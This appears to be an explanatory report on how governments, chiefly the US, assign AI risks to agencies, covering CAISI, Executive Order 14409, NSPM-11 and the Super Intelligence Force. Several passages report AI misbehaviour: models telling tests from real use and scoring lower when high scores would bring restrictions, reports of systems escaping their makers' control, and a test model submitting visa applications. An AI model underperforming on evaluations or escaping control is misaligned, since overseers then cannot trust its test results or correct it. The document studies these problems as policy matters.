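# Which government agencies are responsible for which AI risks, and why it matters

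## What does it mean for an agency to be responsible for an AI risk?

Governments divide responsibility for the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) among defense ministries, intelligence services, standards offices, health and labor departments, communications regulators, consumer-protection bodies and the staff of presidents and prime ministers. Each country divides it differently. The division matters because each agency applies its own laws, staff and habits of secrecy to the risks it handles. Misalignment, biological misuse, disinformation and labor disruption fall to especially different parts of government.

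A responsible agency is the body that has the mandate for a risk and that the rest of government expects to act on it. It may lack the powers, staff or money to do so.

### The four risks

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organizations, gives a simple example. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A similar failure might cause harm in a system that can run code or move money. In the severe case, called loss of control, people cannot correct or stop the system. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is.

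Biological misuse is the use of AI to help make or spread a harmful biological agent, such as a virus or a toxin. For example, a person with no laboratory training might ask a chatbot why a virus culture keeps failing and get an answer that works. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3, already an old model, outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. The same answers are useful to people who develop vaccines, so a chatbot that refused all such questions would also deprive them of help.

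Disinformation is false or deceptive content that someone spreads on purpose. It becomes an AI risk when AI makes or spreads the content, such as a faked recording of a candidate released two days before a vote. When another state runs the disinformation, it is foreign interference. AI can already write such material about as well as people do. In an experiment with 8,221 participants, AI-written propaganda shifted readers' stated agreement by about 21 percentage points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda. A February 2026 review by Bengio and colleagues found much less evidence from outside the laboratory.

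Labor disruption covers the job losses, stalled hiring and worse pay or conditions that AI causes. Four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, writing jobs on one online freelance platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Neither drop involved misuse, and ChatGPT was working as OpenAI intended.

These risks require different kinds of work from a government. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, sorts risks by urgency and by how far the harm could reach. Harm that recurs and spreads quickly, such as that from faked recordings, needs fast containment. Harm that builds up over years, such as the loss of entry-level jobs, needs monitoring and early adjustment. Harm that nobody can undo, such as that from an engineered pathogen or a system no one can stop, calls for testing AI systems before release. An agency with the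 right staff for one of these jobs may be poorly suited to another.

### The parts of responsibility

*Functional Government in 3-D* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2013) separates an agency's subject, such as air pollution or small business, from its function, which is what the agency does about that subject: monitoring, spreading information, financing, planning, setting standards or enforcing them. According to the paper, people who reorganize governments usually argue about subjects and forget functions. The problem goes further with AI, because an agency can be assigned a subject and still lack most of what it would need to perform any function.

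The mandate, meaning the assignment itself, can come from a statute, an executive order or a minister's decision. The source matters because if one administration creates an office by its own decision, the next can rename or close it. In June 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives advanced a bill to write CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing center, into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

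Legal powers are a separate matter. They include the authority to demand documents, inspect premises, impose fines or keep a product off the market. Expertise and money are also separate matters, but for AI the two are closely linked, because people who can test an advanced model can earn far more at the companies that build one. For this reason, the Federation of American Scientists' memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which proposes a larger US testing center, calls for special hiring rules. It estimates that the center would cost $155–275 million to set up and another $67–155 million a year.

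Access to models is the part of responsibility with the fewest parallels in older regulation. A food inspector can buy the food, but the most capable AI models are often kept on a company's own computers, and an agency can see them before release only if the company agrees or the law requires it to give access. The last part is a duty to report to the public or the legislature. Without that duty, an agency can learn a great deal without publishing any of it.

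An agency can have a mandate but lack the authority or resources to carry it out fully. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares CAISI with the American road-safety regulator, which crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. CAISI is tasked with assessing new AI models, but it depends on companies' voluntary cooperation and has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. By November 2026 it had also stopped publishing its research.

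Many governments have found it easier to set up a body to oversee AI than to equip it. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organization, but weaker in technical evaluation, compliance checks and accountability. The assessment relies on public information and leaves out military uses of AI, so a country that tests models in secret would look less prepared than it is.

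An agency can also have powers that it lacks the expertise to use. For example, a consumer-protection agency may be able to demand every document a developer has about a model's training but have no staff who can understand them.

### The kinds of agency

Most agencies that now deal with AI are much older than the technology and approach it with the tools they already had. The table shows the usual pattern, though individual countries depart from it. "Center of government" means the offices that directly serve a president or prime minister, such as the White House offices and the UK Cabinet Office.

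| Kind of body | Usual mission | Usual tools | Default on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense ministry | Deter and fight wars | Purchasing contracts, research funding, its own laboratories | Secret on operations and weapons; partly open on budgets and contracts |
| Intelligence service | Find out what rivals are doing and warn the government | Secret collection, analysis, technical testing; seldom any power to regulate companies | Secret, with occasional public warnings |
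| Commerce department or standards body | Support trade and industry; agree on how to measure things | Technical standards, test methods, export controls | Open, with drafts for comment; closed on trade secrets |
| Health department | Prevent and treat disease | Disease surveillance, research grants, laboratory rules, stockpiles | Open on statistics and guidance; closed on patients and some work with pathogens |
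| Labor department | Protect workers and help people into jobs | Statistics, inspections, training, unemployment benefits | Open, often on a fixed calendar |
| Communications regulator | Oversee broadcasting, telephone networks and, in some countries, online platforms | Licenses, codes of practice, demands for information, fines | Open on rules and decisions; closed on confidential company filings |
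| Consumer-protection body | Stop unfair or deceptive business practices | Demands for documents, lawsuits, settlements, orders to change a product | Closed during an investigation; open once it sues or settles |
| Center of government | Set priorities and settle disputes between departments | Executive orders or cabinet decisions, budgets, appointments | Private advice; open when the leader chooses |

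Two events from the summer of 2026 show these habits applied to nearly the same task. In July the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, announced a platform that grades AI models in selected areas using exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A week later the White House finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but disclosed neither the document nor the measures that testers would use (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). A standards body would normally have published a draft and asked for comments.

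A default is only a tendency, though. CAISI belongs to NIST, and it went quiet all the same.

### Evaluations, early access and secrecy

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score. In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as attackers and look for inputs that make the model misbehave. An uplift study gives the same task to people who have the model and to people who have, for example, only an internet connection, then compares their results to estimate how much the model helps. Doing this directly for biological weapons could break national security law or the treaty that bans such weapons, so researchers often substitute harmless procedures, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and then have to guess how well the results predict performance on actual weapons work.

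A reassuring test result is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that in some experiments models scored lower when researchers told them that a high score would bring restrictions. A red team that finds nothing may also have had too little time or access. It also matters who did the testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce themselves or buy from vendors they choose. "Entirely" is too strong, because Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had drawn on tests of more than 30 advanced systems by December 2025, but governments still see only some of the information that developers have.

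Pre-release access is a government's or outside tester's use of a model before customers get it. It is valuable because the developer can still add safeguards, restrict some uses or postpone the release. Once other businesses have built products on the model, changes disrupt them too. A tester may use the same interface as a customer or receive a version without its safety filters. Some tests require the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and the agency then has to run the model on its own machines. The Federation of American Scientists memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough for that work, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models. The main expense is guarding the machines against foreign spies, who could run the model themselves if they stole the weights.

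Classification restricts information by law to people who have a security clearance and a need to know. Officials mark a document according to the damage that its disclosure could do, and a person who leaks it risks prosecution. Commercial confidentiality is weaker and rests on contracts and trade-secret law. In a classified setting, testers can use real secrets to judge a model's answers, which allows tests that can't be done in the open, such as whether the model helps with the design of nuclear weapons. However, outside scientists cannot check the work. Biological evaluations are already hard to check because developers and testers give varying amounts of detail and sometimes withhold results altogether. Rules can be secret as well as results. Under Executive Order 14409 in the United States, a model becomes a "covered frontier model" when the director of the National Security Agency finds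 that it passes a classified threshold of cyber capability.

### Lead agencies, shared responsibility and gaps

A lead agency is accountable for a risk as a whole and coordinates the other agencies that work on it. It does not have to do most of the work, and it may have no authority to give the others orders.

Government agencies normally share responsibility. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, explain why American lawmakers often give overlapping or fragmented tasks to several agencies. The Administrative Conference of the U.S. (2012), a federal body that studies how agencies work, adopted their term "shared regulatory space". The term covers duplicated duties and, more often, closely related duties that successive laws have given to different agencies within a larger undertaking. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*, a study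 of policymaking between agencies, cites a count in which the average US law delegates to almost three executive agencies. Agencies do most of their joint policymaking voluntarily, without an order from Congress or the president.

Agencies can work on the same subject without duplicating each other's work. In an example from Camacho and Glicksman, one office writes the rules for small businesses while another collects statistics about them. Similarly, a labor department that counts the jobs lost to AI would not overlap with an education department that pays for retraining. But a government can divide this work well and still fail to coordinate it. The retraining program could ignore the job figures, for example.

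A gap is a risk, or a function, that no agency covers. Gaps in function are easy to overlook because several agencies may already work on the subject. For example, fewer than 30% of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference assessment had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI failures and sharing near misses. In the other countries, a developer whose system escapes its test environment might find agencies for cybersecurity, consumer protection and biological threats, but none responsible for recording what happened. The Federation of American Scientists memo suggests that the United States consider a reporting system with the power to compel evidence, similar to that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes.

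## Why does a risk go to one agency rather than another?

Political scientists and legal scholars have several explanations for how governments assign responsibility, most of which come from studying older problems such as food safety, policing and car emissions. More than one explanation can be true of the same decision. But each leads to different expectations about who will get a task and when, so they can be checked against a particular case.

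### How people describe the problem

Officials often choose an agency by deciding what kind of problem they have. If they see a faked recording of a candidate as fraud, they will probably turn to prosecutors, but if they see it as an attack by another state, they will turn to the intelligence services.

Securitization theory deals with problems that people describe as threats to survival. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), they kept the traditional link between security and survival but applied it to five sectors: military, environmental, economic, societal and political. A warning that AI will cause mass unemployment could therefore make labor disruption a security issue, even without a military threat.

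In this theory, calling something a threat is a "speech act", meaning that a person does something by saying the words. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* quotes the book's comparison with placing a bet, making a promise or naming a ship. An official who warns that AI could bring down the power grid is also asking for permission to act outside normal politics, perhaps in secret or without the usual vote. The audience can refuse, as E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* notes, and the issue then stays within normal politics.

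The theory is about how issues become security matters, so applying it to agencies extends it. If the extension is right, a risk should move toward defense and intelligence bodies after leaders describe it as a threat to survival and their audience agrees. Evidence against the theory would be a civilian agency keeping a risk even though the audience accepted the warning, or a defense ministry taking over a risk that nobody had described as a threat to survival. Evidence that the audience agreed has to come from a separate source, such as votes or polls, because inferring agreement from the defense ministry's new role would make the theory impossible to disprove.

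### Existing laws and existing experts

Passing a new law takes time, so a government may give a new risk to whichever agency already has a law that could cover it. In 2007, for example, the US Supreme Court read the Clean Air Act as covering greenhouse gases. As Freeman and Rossi note, this gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authority over car emissions that potentially overlapped with the road-safety regulator's authority over fuel economy. The Congress that passed the act may not have foreseen this.

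Such accidents may together produce an arrangement that nobody would choose as a whole. President Obama joked in 2011 that the Interior Department was in charge of salmon in fresh water and the Commerce Department in salt water. These arrangements are hard to undo because agencies, the committees that oversee them and the groups that benefit from them all resist losing anything.

If this explanation is right, an AI risk will go first to an agency whose legal authority already covers something similar, even if that agency is an odd choice in other ways. The explanation fails when a government passes over an agency with clear legal authority for one without it.

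A more flattering explanation is that lawmakers choose agencies for their expertise. Freeman and Rossi suggest that some lawmakers divide authority because complicated problems need the skills of several agencies. In American food safety, the Food and Drug Administration sets standards for most foods, the Agriculture Department handles meat and poultry, and the EPA limits pesticide residues. If an agency had to look for qualified staff after it got a task, that is evidence against this explanation. The relevant expertise is what the agency had when it got the task, because an agency that has held a task for ten years will usually have become expert in it, whatever the original reason for the choice.

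### Shocks and political leaders

A disaster or sudden discovery can give the lead to the agency that was already responding or the one that had a plan ready. It can also lead to a new body. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council to watch for dangers to the whole financial system and made the Treasury secretary its chair. But Congress left most of the existing regulators in place, so the fragmentation that many people had blamed for the crisis remained.

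If shocks matter, assignments should change soon after them, in favor of the agencies they made prominent. A plan that officials had settled before the shock would count against this, as would a similar shock that changed nothing. Timing alone is weak evidence because there is nearly always a recent disaster to point to. A shock also tends to explain the timing of a government's action better than its choice of agency.

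Lawmakers also have political reasons for choosing one agency over another. Members of Congress try to expand the agencies that their committees oversee. In 2009 Collin Peterson, chair of the House Agriculture Committee, insisted that the Agriculture Department rather than the EPA certify farmers' contributions to a proposed carbon market. Dividing authority among agencies also lets members claim credit for popular decisions and blame someone else's agency for unpopular ones. Congress may also divide authority to make a policy harder for the president to control. Freeman and Rossi reason that if it does, it should divide authority more when lawmakers expect the president and Congress to belong to different parties.

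Lawmakers sometimes divide a mandate between agencies as a compromise. Freeman and Rossi illustrate this with a model of bargaining over car emissions, in which policy can vary in how strictly it protects the environment and how much it protects established manufacturers. The president, the House and the Senate each have a preferred combination, and they will agree only to a policy that all three prefer to leaving things alone. On its own, one agency would choose a policy too strict to win their agreement, and the other would choose one too friendly to manufacturers. If lawmakers give the job to both, the agencies have to bargain, and all three parties would accept some of the possible compromises, though the agencies may not settle on one of those.

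Presidents have reason to prefer agencies whose heads they can dismiss, because they have more control over them. If control decides which agency is made responsible for an AI risk, presidents should favor executive departments over independent commissions and keep their own staff involved. If a president gave an important risk to an independent commission and kept no say in what it did, that choice would be hard to explain by a desire for control.

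### Agencies that want the work and agencies that don't

Agencies also take part in these decisions. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that they do not always want more power. In advice quoted in Busuioc's *Friend or Foe?*, he told agency heads to look for tasks that nobody else performs, fight organizations that try to take over their own tasks, and be wary of joint ventures. He also advised them to avoid new tasks that differ greatly from their agency's central mission. In an earlier book on the FBI and narcotics agents, quoted in The New York Sun, Wilson concluded that officials want autonomy more than large budgets or new powers.

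davekasten, a policy consultant, collects some of James Q. Wilson's examples in a review of Wilson's *Bureaucracy*. The FBI did not want money for narcotics investigations, because agents could solve a kidnapping but not drug trafficking. The Agriculture Department tried to give away food stamps, which made up two-thirds of its budget. The Social Security Administration was good at sending checks to retired people and proud of it. When Congress added disability benefits, the agency's staff had to judge who was disabled. Morale collapsed and the agency missed its deadlines.

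Busuioc adds reputation to Wilson's account to explain why national authorities responded differently to two similar European Union agencies. Police forces were reluctant to work with Europol, the law-enforcement agency, while border authorities cooperated fairly smoothly with Frontex, the border agency. Busuioc argues from documents and interviews that cooperation with Europol threatened what made the police forces distinctive, while Frontex helped border authorities do their work without competing for their role. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but they show that agencies with similar formal duties can behave very differently. Herrera and Ting model the same dilemma mathematically in *Turf Wars*. In their model, an agency that shares an issue makes the joint work more productive but also creates a competitor for a prize of fixed size.

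If Wilson is right about turf, agencies will lobby for AI work that resembles what they already do well and avoid work that is unfamiliar and likely to fail visibly. A health department might welcome research on how chatbots affect vaccine development but resist having to certify that a chatbot is safe. It would be evidence against Wilson's view if an agency campaigned for an unfamiliar, thankless task or gave up part of its central mission without resisting.

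### Is overlap waste or insurance?

Under any of these explanations, two or more agencies can end up with the same risk. Critics usually complain that overlap wastes money and lets each agency leave the work to the others. Freeman and Rossi cite the legal scholar Jason Marisam, who considers this evasion the most common result of duplicate mandates. In 2008 Congress's auditors found that divided responsibility for food safety had led to inconsistent oversight, ineffective coordination and inefficient use of resources.

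The political scientist Martin Landau defended overlap in government in a 1969 article. It opens with a plane making an emergency landing after its rudder failed, which the pilot could compensate for with other parts of the aircraft. Landau thought governments should have backups too. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), an essay on military purchasing, explains the arithmetic. If a process has 100 steps that must all work, and each works 99% of the time, the whole process succeeds only 36.6% of the time. Backups make failure less likely. If one agency misses a dangerous model one time in ten, two such agencies will both miss it one time in a hundred, and three will all miss it one time in a thousand.

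That calculation assumes that the agencies fail independently. The DC-10 airliner had three separate hydraulic systems, and engineers thought it impossible to lose all of them, but in 1989 debris from a single engine failure disabled all three. Similarly, if three agencies rely on the same test report from a developer, one error in it could mislead all three.

When two agencies share a task, each may work less hard because it knows about the other. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticizes earlier work for leaving this out. In Ting's model, agencies choose how much effort to make and may want different policies from the leader who appoints them. A second agency can then serve as a check on one that is pursuing its own aims, as well as a backup.

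Landau's better argument may be that an organization with the absolute minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes the passage where he warns of this. The 2022 essay gives an example from rocket launches. The Pentagon was paying an average of more than $400 million per launch, and it took a competitor, SpaceX, to show that a launch could cost less than $100 million.

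Freeman and Rossi think "redundancy" is usually the wrong word, because agencies that seem to duplicate each other often have different tools. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce competition law, but only the Justice Department brings criminal cases. Some shared mandates give each agency a veto, as when several must approve a power line across federal land.

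Both views of overlap are partly right, because it helps agencies find dangers but can hinder their response. A second agency that looks for dangers adds protection at little cost, provided that it checks independently. Freeman and Rossi give the example of a Coast Guard inspector who finds a fault on an oil rig that the offshore regulator missed. But once someone has found the danger, two agencies with equal authority can each wait for the other to act, or give a company contradictory orders.

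### One capability, four readings

In the months before Executive Order 14409, the AI company Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos could discover thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Anthropic had not intended the model to be a hacking tool. It delayed the release and gave 150 important participants in cyber defense a preview so they could fix the flaws before attackers found them.

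The US government could reasonably describe such a model in at least four ways. The table shows which agency each description points to and what role that agency received in the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

| The model as | What the government would want to do | Agency | Part in the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defective product | Make the seller fix, restrict or withdraw it | FTC, or the Consumer Product Safety Commission if the product is a physical one | None by name |
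| A standards problem | Agree on how to measure the ability and when it is dangerous | NIST | Consulted |
| A danger to banks | Warn banks and stop one break-in from spreading through the financial system | Treasury | Forms a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws; shares the work of designing the tests |
| A weapon | Measure its power in secret and keep it from enemies | National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department | Decides which models pass the threshold |

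Other readings are possible. Someone who saw a threat to hospitals and power companies would naturally choose the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Even under the product reading, a consumer-protection agency might conclude that the companies whose software contains the flaws had sold the defective product, and that Mythos had merely found the defects.

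The view of AI as a weapon fits the NSA's role well, and so does the agency's long experience of breaking into computers and defending them. The order also describes advanced AI as a national security matter. Securitization theory explains less about the powers the NSA received. The president rejected a stricter draft, and the final order rules out mandatory licensing. People in government accepted the security argument enough to involve an intelligence agency, but they didn't give it the power to stop a release.

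### Why does the Treasury come first?

The order lists the Treasury first among the three departments responsible for the tests. This may mean very little, because the secretaries of the Treasury, defense and homeland security appear in the same sequence in the line of presidential succession. The clearinghouse is better evidence that somebody chose the Treasury deliberately, because the Treasury leads it alone and consults the NSA and CISA, which know far more about software flaws.

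The order doesn't say why the Treasury got the clearinghouse. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) calls Mythos a major driver of the government's discussions, which helps to explain why the order appeared in June 2026, but not why it chose the Treasury. Existing law fits CISA's part in the order, because the Department of Homeland Security could already issue binding security directives to civilian agencies. But it does little to explain the Treasury's part. Companies join the clearinghouse voluntarily, so almost any department could have run it without new legal powers.

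Presidential control might explain why the order omits the FTC and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which Congress set up as independent commissions. It can't explain the preference for the Treasury over Homeland Security, because the president can dismiss both secretaries.

That leaves the danger to banks as the most plausible explanation. Flaws in software that many banks use could cause trouble at all of them at once, and the Treasury secretary already chairs the council that watches for such dangers. The text of the order supports this explanation only slightly, since it mentions community banks once, in a list with rural hospitals and local utilities. Rivalry between agencies could also have played a part. The Treasury may have asked for the job, or the NSA and CISA may each have preferred the Treasury to the other.

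The drafts show that officials were still adjusting the departments' roles late in the process. Washington Technology reports that the final version has the commerce secretary work through the director of NIST, a condition missing from the initial draft. That could reflect respect for NIST's expertise or an attempt to limit the secretary's role. Finding out why the Treasury leads the clearinghouse would require the departments' comments on the drafts or testimony from the people who wrote them.

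## Who handles misalignment in the United States?

No US federal agency has an explicit, permanent mandate for misalignment in the AI models that companies sell to the public, but several have related tasks. CAISI tests models for dangers to national security, the NSA measures how well they can hack, and the Defense Department and intelligence services must keep control of the AI they use. Since October 2026, a White House task force has also been telling companies to report incidents. Some of the rules are classified, so an agency may have a secret assignment, but the public could not hold the agency to it.

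### The testing center at the Commerce Department

The Biden administration founded CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and placed it in NIST, which does not regulate companies. According to ABC News, the leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the institute and to follow the administration's guidelines on tests and transparency reports.

Soon after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he ordered officials to end his predecessor's measures for regulating advanced models (Klare, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, 2026). However, his administration kept the institute his predecessor had founded, and in June 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety".

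In April 2026 the government hired a new director for the center and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director, so the center has had no full-time leader.

By then, two White House officials had begun helping to run the center. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross to co-manage it about six months before October, according to a senior Commerce Department official cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the news site The Information. Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Cairncross is the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The government fired the center's director in roughly the same month as the invitation, but neither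 news report connects the two events.

The second renaming came from an executive order that Trump signed on September 29, 2026, to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of an "Era of Super Intelligence". By October the center was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human, but the president uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the new name does not mean that the center has a special mandate for superhuman systems.

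On October 12, Reuters reported that, according to a White House official, there was a plan to move three unnamed senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Four weeks later, two former government officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center is still formally part of the Commerce Department.

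The center's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a larger center, and its lowest estimate of the running cost is more than six times the existing center's budget. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the center is meant to test, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

### What Executive Order 14409 measures

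Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Section 3, on frontier models, gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to build a secret test of hacking ability and design a voluntary arrangement for early access. The table follows the Federal Register text. The "science assistant" is the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, a post Kratsios also holds.

| Step | Who acts | Whom they consult |
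|---|---|---|
| Build a classified benchmark of cyber ability and set a threshold | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA | The National Cyber Director, on behalf of the White House chief of staff; the science assistant; NIST, on behalf of the commerce secretary |
| Decide that a model is covered | The director of the NSA | The National Cyber Director, the science assistant, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Defense Department officials |
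| Design the voluntary framework | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, with AI developers | The same White House officials and NIST |
| Give the government access to a covered model | The developer, if it agrees | Nobody |
| Choose the trusted partners who get the model early | The developer and the government together | Nobody |

NIST has a say in designing the benchmark but is not among those the NSA director consults before the decision. The order does not mention CAISI, but Reuters reports that the center has a role in the testing framework. The order allows for such a role by permitting coordination with other agencies "as appropriate".

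The wording of the second step is slightly ambiguous. The order first directs officials to determine the threshold, then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, which could mean the threshold, the decision about each model, or both. On any reading, the NSA makes the final decision on which models count.

A developer may ask the government, while a model is still under development, whether it meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners, such as the operators of power grids. Those partners get the model before ordinary customers, so the government may see it well ahead of the public release. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer two days, or none, without breaking any rule.

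The bar on mandatory licensing at the end of section 3 limits only how officials may read that section. Agencies keep their powers under other laws, and Congress could still require licenses.

The benchmark measures how well a model can hack when someone asks it to. A tester might give the model a practice network and count how many machines it takes over. To look for misalignment, the tester would instead assign ordinary work, leave an opportunity to break the rules, and see whether the model takes it. A model's hacking skill doesn't reliably show how it will behave in the second test.

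Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the White House task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications. The model did not need to hack anything, and filling in a government form requires almost none of the skill that the NSA measures.

Still, the benchmark is useful for dealing with misalignment. A misaligned model that can break into other computers is much harder to contain than one that can't, so the NSA's threshold helps identify the models whose failures could do the most damage, though it is little help in judging how likely those failures are.

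Section 4 of the order directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. This is also a poor fit for misalignment, because the main federal computer-crime law applies to intentional access, and a developer whose misaligned model broke into a system may not have intended the access.

### Does anyone have an explicit mandate?

The administration set out CAISI's tasks most fully in its July 2025 strategy, available in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Under the plan, CAISI leads the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks. The plan's examples include cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and new kinds of security flaw, but not models that pursue the wrong aims.

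CAISI is also supposed to examine AI from rival countries for "backdoors and other malicious behavior". A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently, and tests for one have much in common with tests for misalignment. However, the plan calls for these tests only on adversaries' systems, out of concern that a hostile developer built in the bad behavior. Misalignment can appear even when the developer tries to prevent it.

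The part of the plan closest to misalignment is a research program on interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability means working out what happens inside a model, and robustness means a model keeps working properly in unusual conditions or under attack. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, leads the program with help from CAISI and the National Science Foundation. One reason the plan gives for this work is that the military has difficulty relying on systems it cannot predict. The research might produce good tests for misalignment, but no agency would have to run them on a new model.

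Other parts of the plan deal with AI that has already failed. NIST and CAISI were to work with industry to add AI to standard incident response procedures, and CISA's response manuals were to cover it too. Those procedures could help with a misaligned system once it had caused damage. But the plan presents all of these tasks as recommendations, which create no legal duty.

The White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed three days after the executive order, sets a stronger requirement. The Defense Department, the intelligence services and other national security agencies must make sure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives, and controllability as the ability to monitor what a system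 does and correct it when necessary. A steerable system would, at least in principle, not be misaligned, and a misaligned system could still be corrected if it were controllable.

This is the closest published US policy comes to a rule against misalignment, but it applies only to AI that these agencies use. They use a good deal of it. In May 2026, for example, the Defense Department announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum. If one of those companies sells the same model to a hospital, the requirement does not apply to the hospital's use of it.

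The NSA director and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until October 3, to propose standard methods for testing national security AI. They were to send the proposals to the science assistant and the National Cyber Director for review. Some of the methods may stay classified. The memorandum is addressed to 15 officials, but not to the commerce secretary, and CAISI does not appear in its public text.

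NSPM-11 also canceled an October 2024 memorandum in which Biden had given the AI Safety Institute a larger role. The institute was to arrange voluntary tests of frontier models before release, including tests of whether they could behave maliciously and autonomously. This task still concerned what models could do more than what they were inclined to do, but it came closer to a written mandate to address misalignment than anything CAISI has now.

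NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" to cover detecting and recovering from technical malfunctions, but none of the tasks in its public text uses the term. This suggests that the classified annex may contain more on the subject, though the drafters may instead have cut a task and forgotten to remove the definition.

The public text gives more space to the danger of a company interfering with military AI. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The requirement protects military operations if a supplier changes its mind, but it could also delay a developer that discovers a dangerous tendency in its own model and wants to withdraw or retrain it quickly.

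Klare describes the two June documents as a move to a "more cautious, custodial stance" after a period in which the administration left companies relatively free to act as they chose. "Custodial" seems more apt than "cautious" because the documents mainly cover who may hold powerful AI, who may see it first and who may switch it off. They contain much less about what a model might do without anyone's instruction.

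### The Super Intelligence Force

In September 2026, after reports that AI systems had escaped their makers' control, Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary accord that he called "morally binding". On October 4 he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal work on AI.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, chairs the group. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists Vice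 President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) adds the defense secretary and David Sacks, formerly Trump's main AI adviser. None of these articles names the commerce secretary, whose department houses CAISI.

The federal government is still officially working out its role in AI. The task force has 120 days from October 15, when it adopted its charter at its first official meeting, to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. The report is due around February 12, 2027.

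At that meeting the task force commissioned a separate study from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability", according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The third subject could easily include misalignment. But the panel can only give advice, and its study will not make any agency responsible for acting on it.

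The task force also assigned Michael to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. Clayton and Cairncross are to lead a working group on the accord. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". But nobody at the meeting discussed new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the warning.

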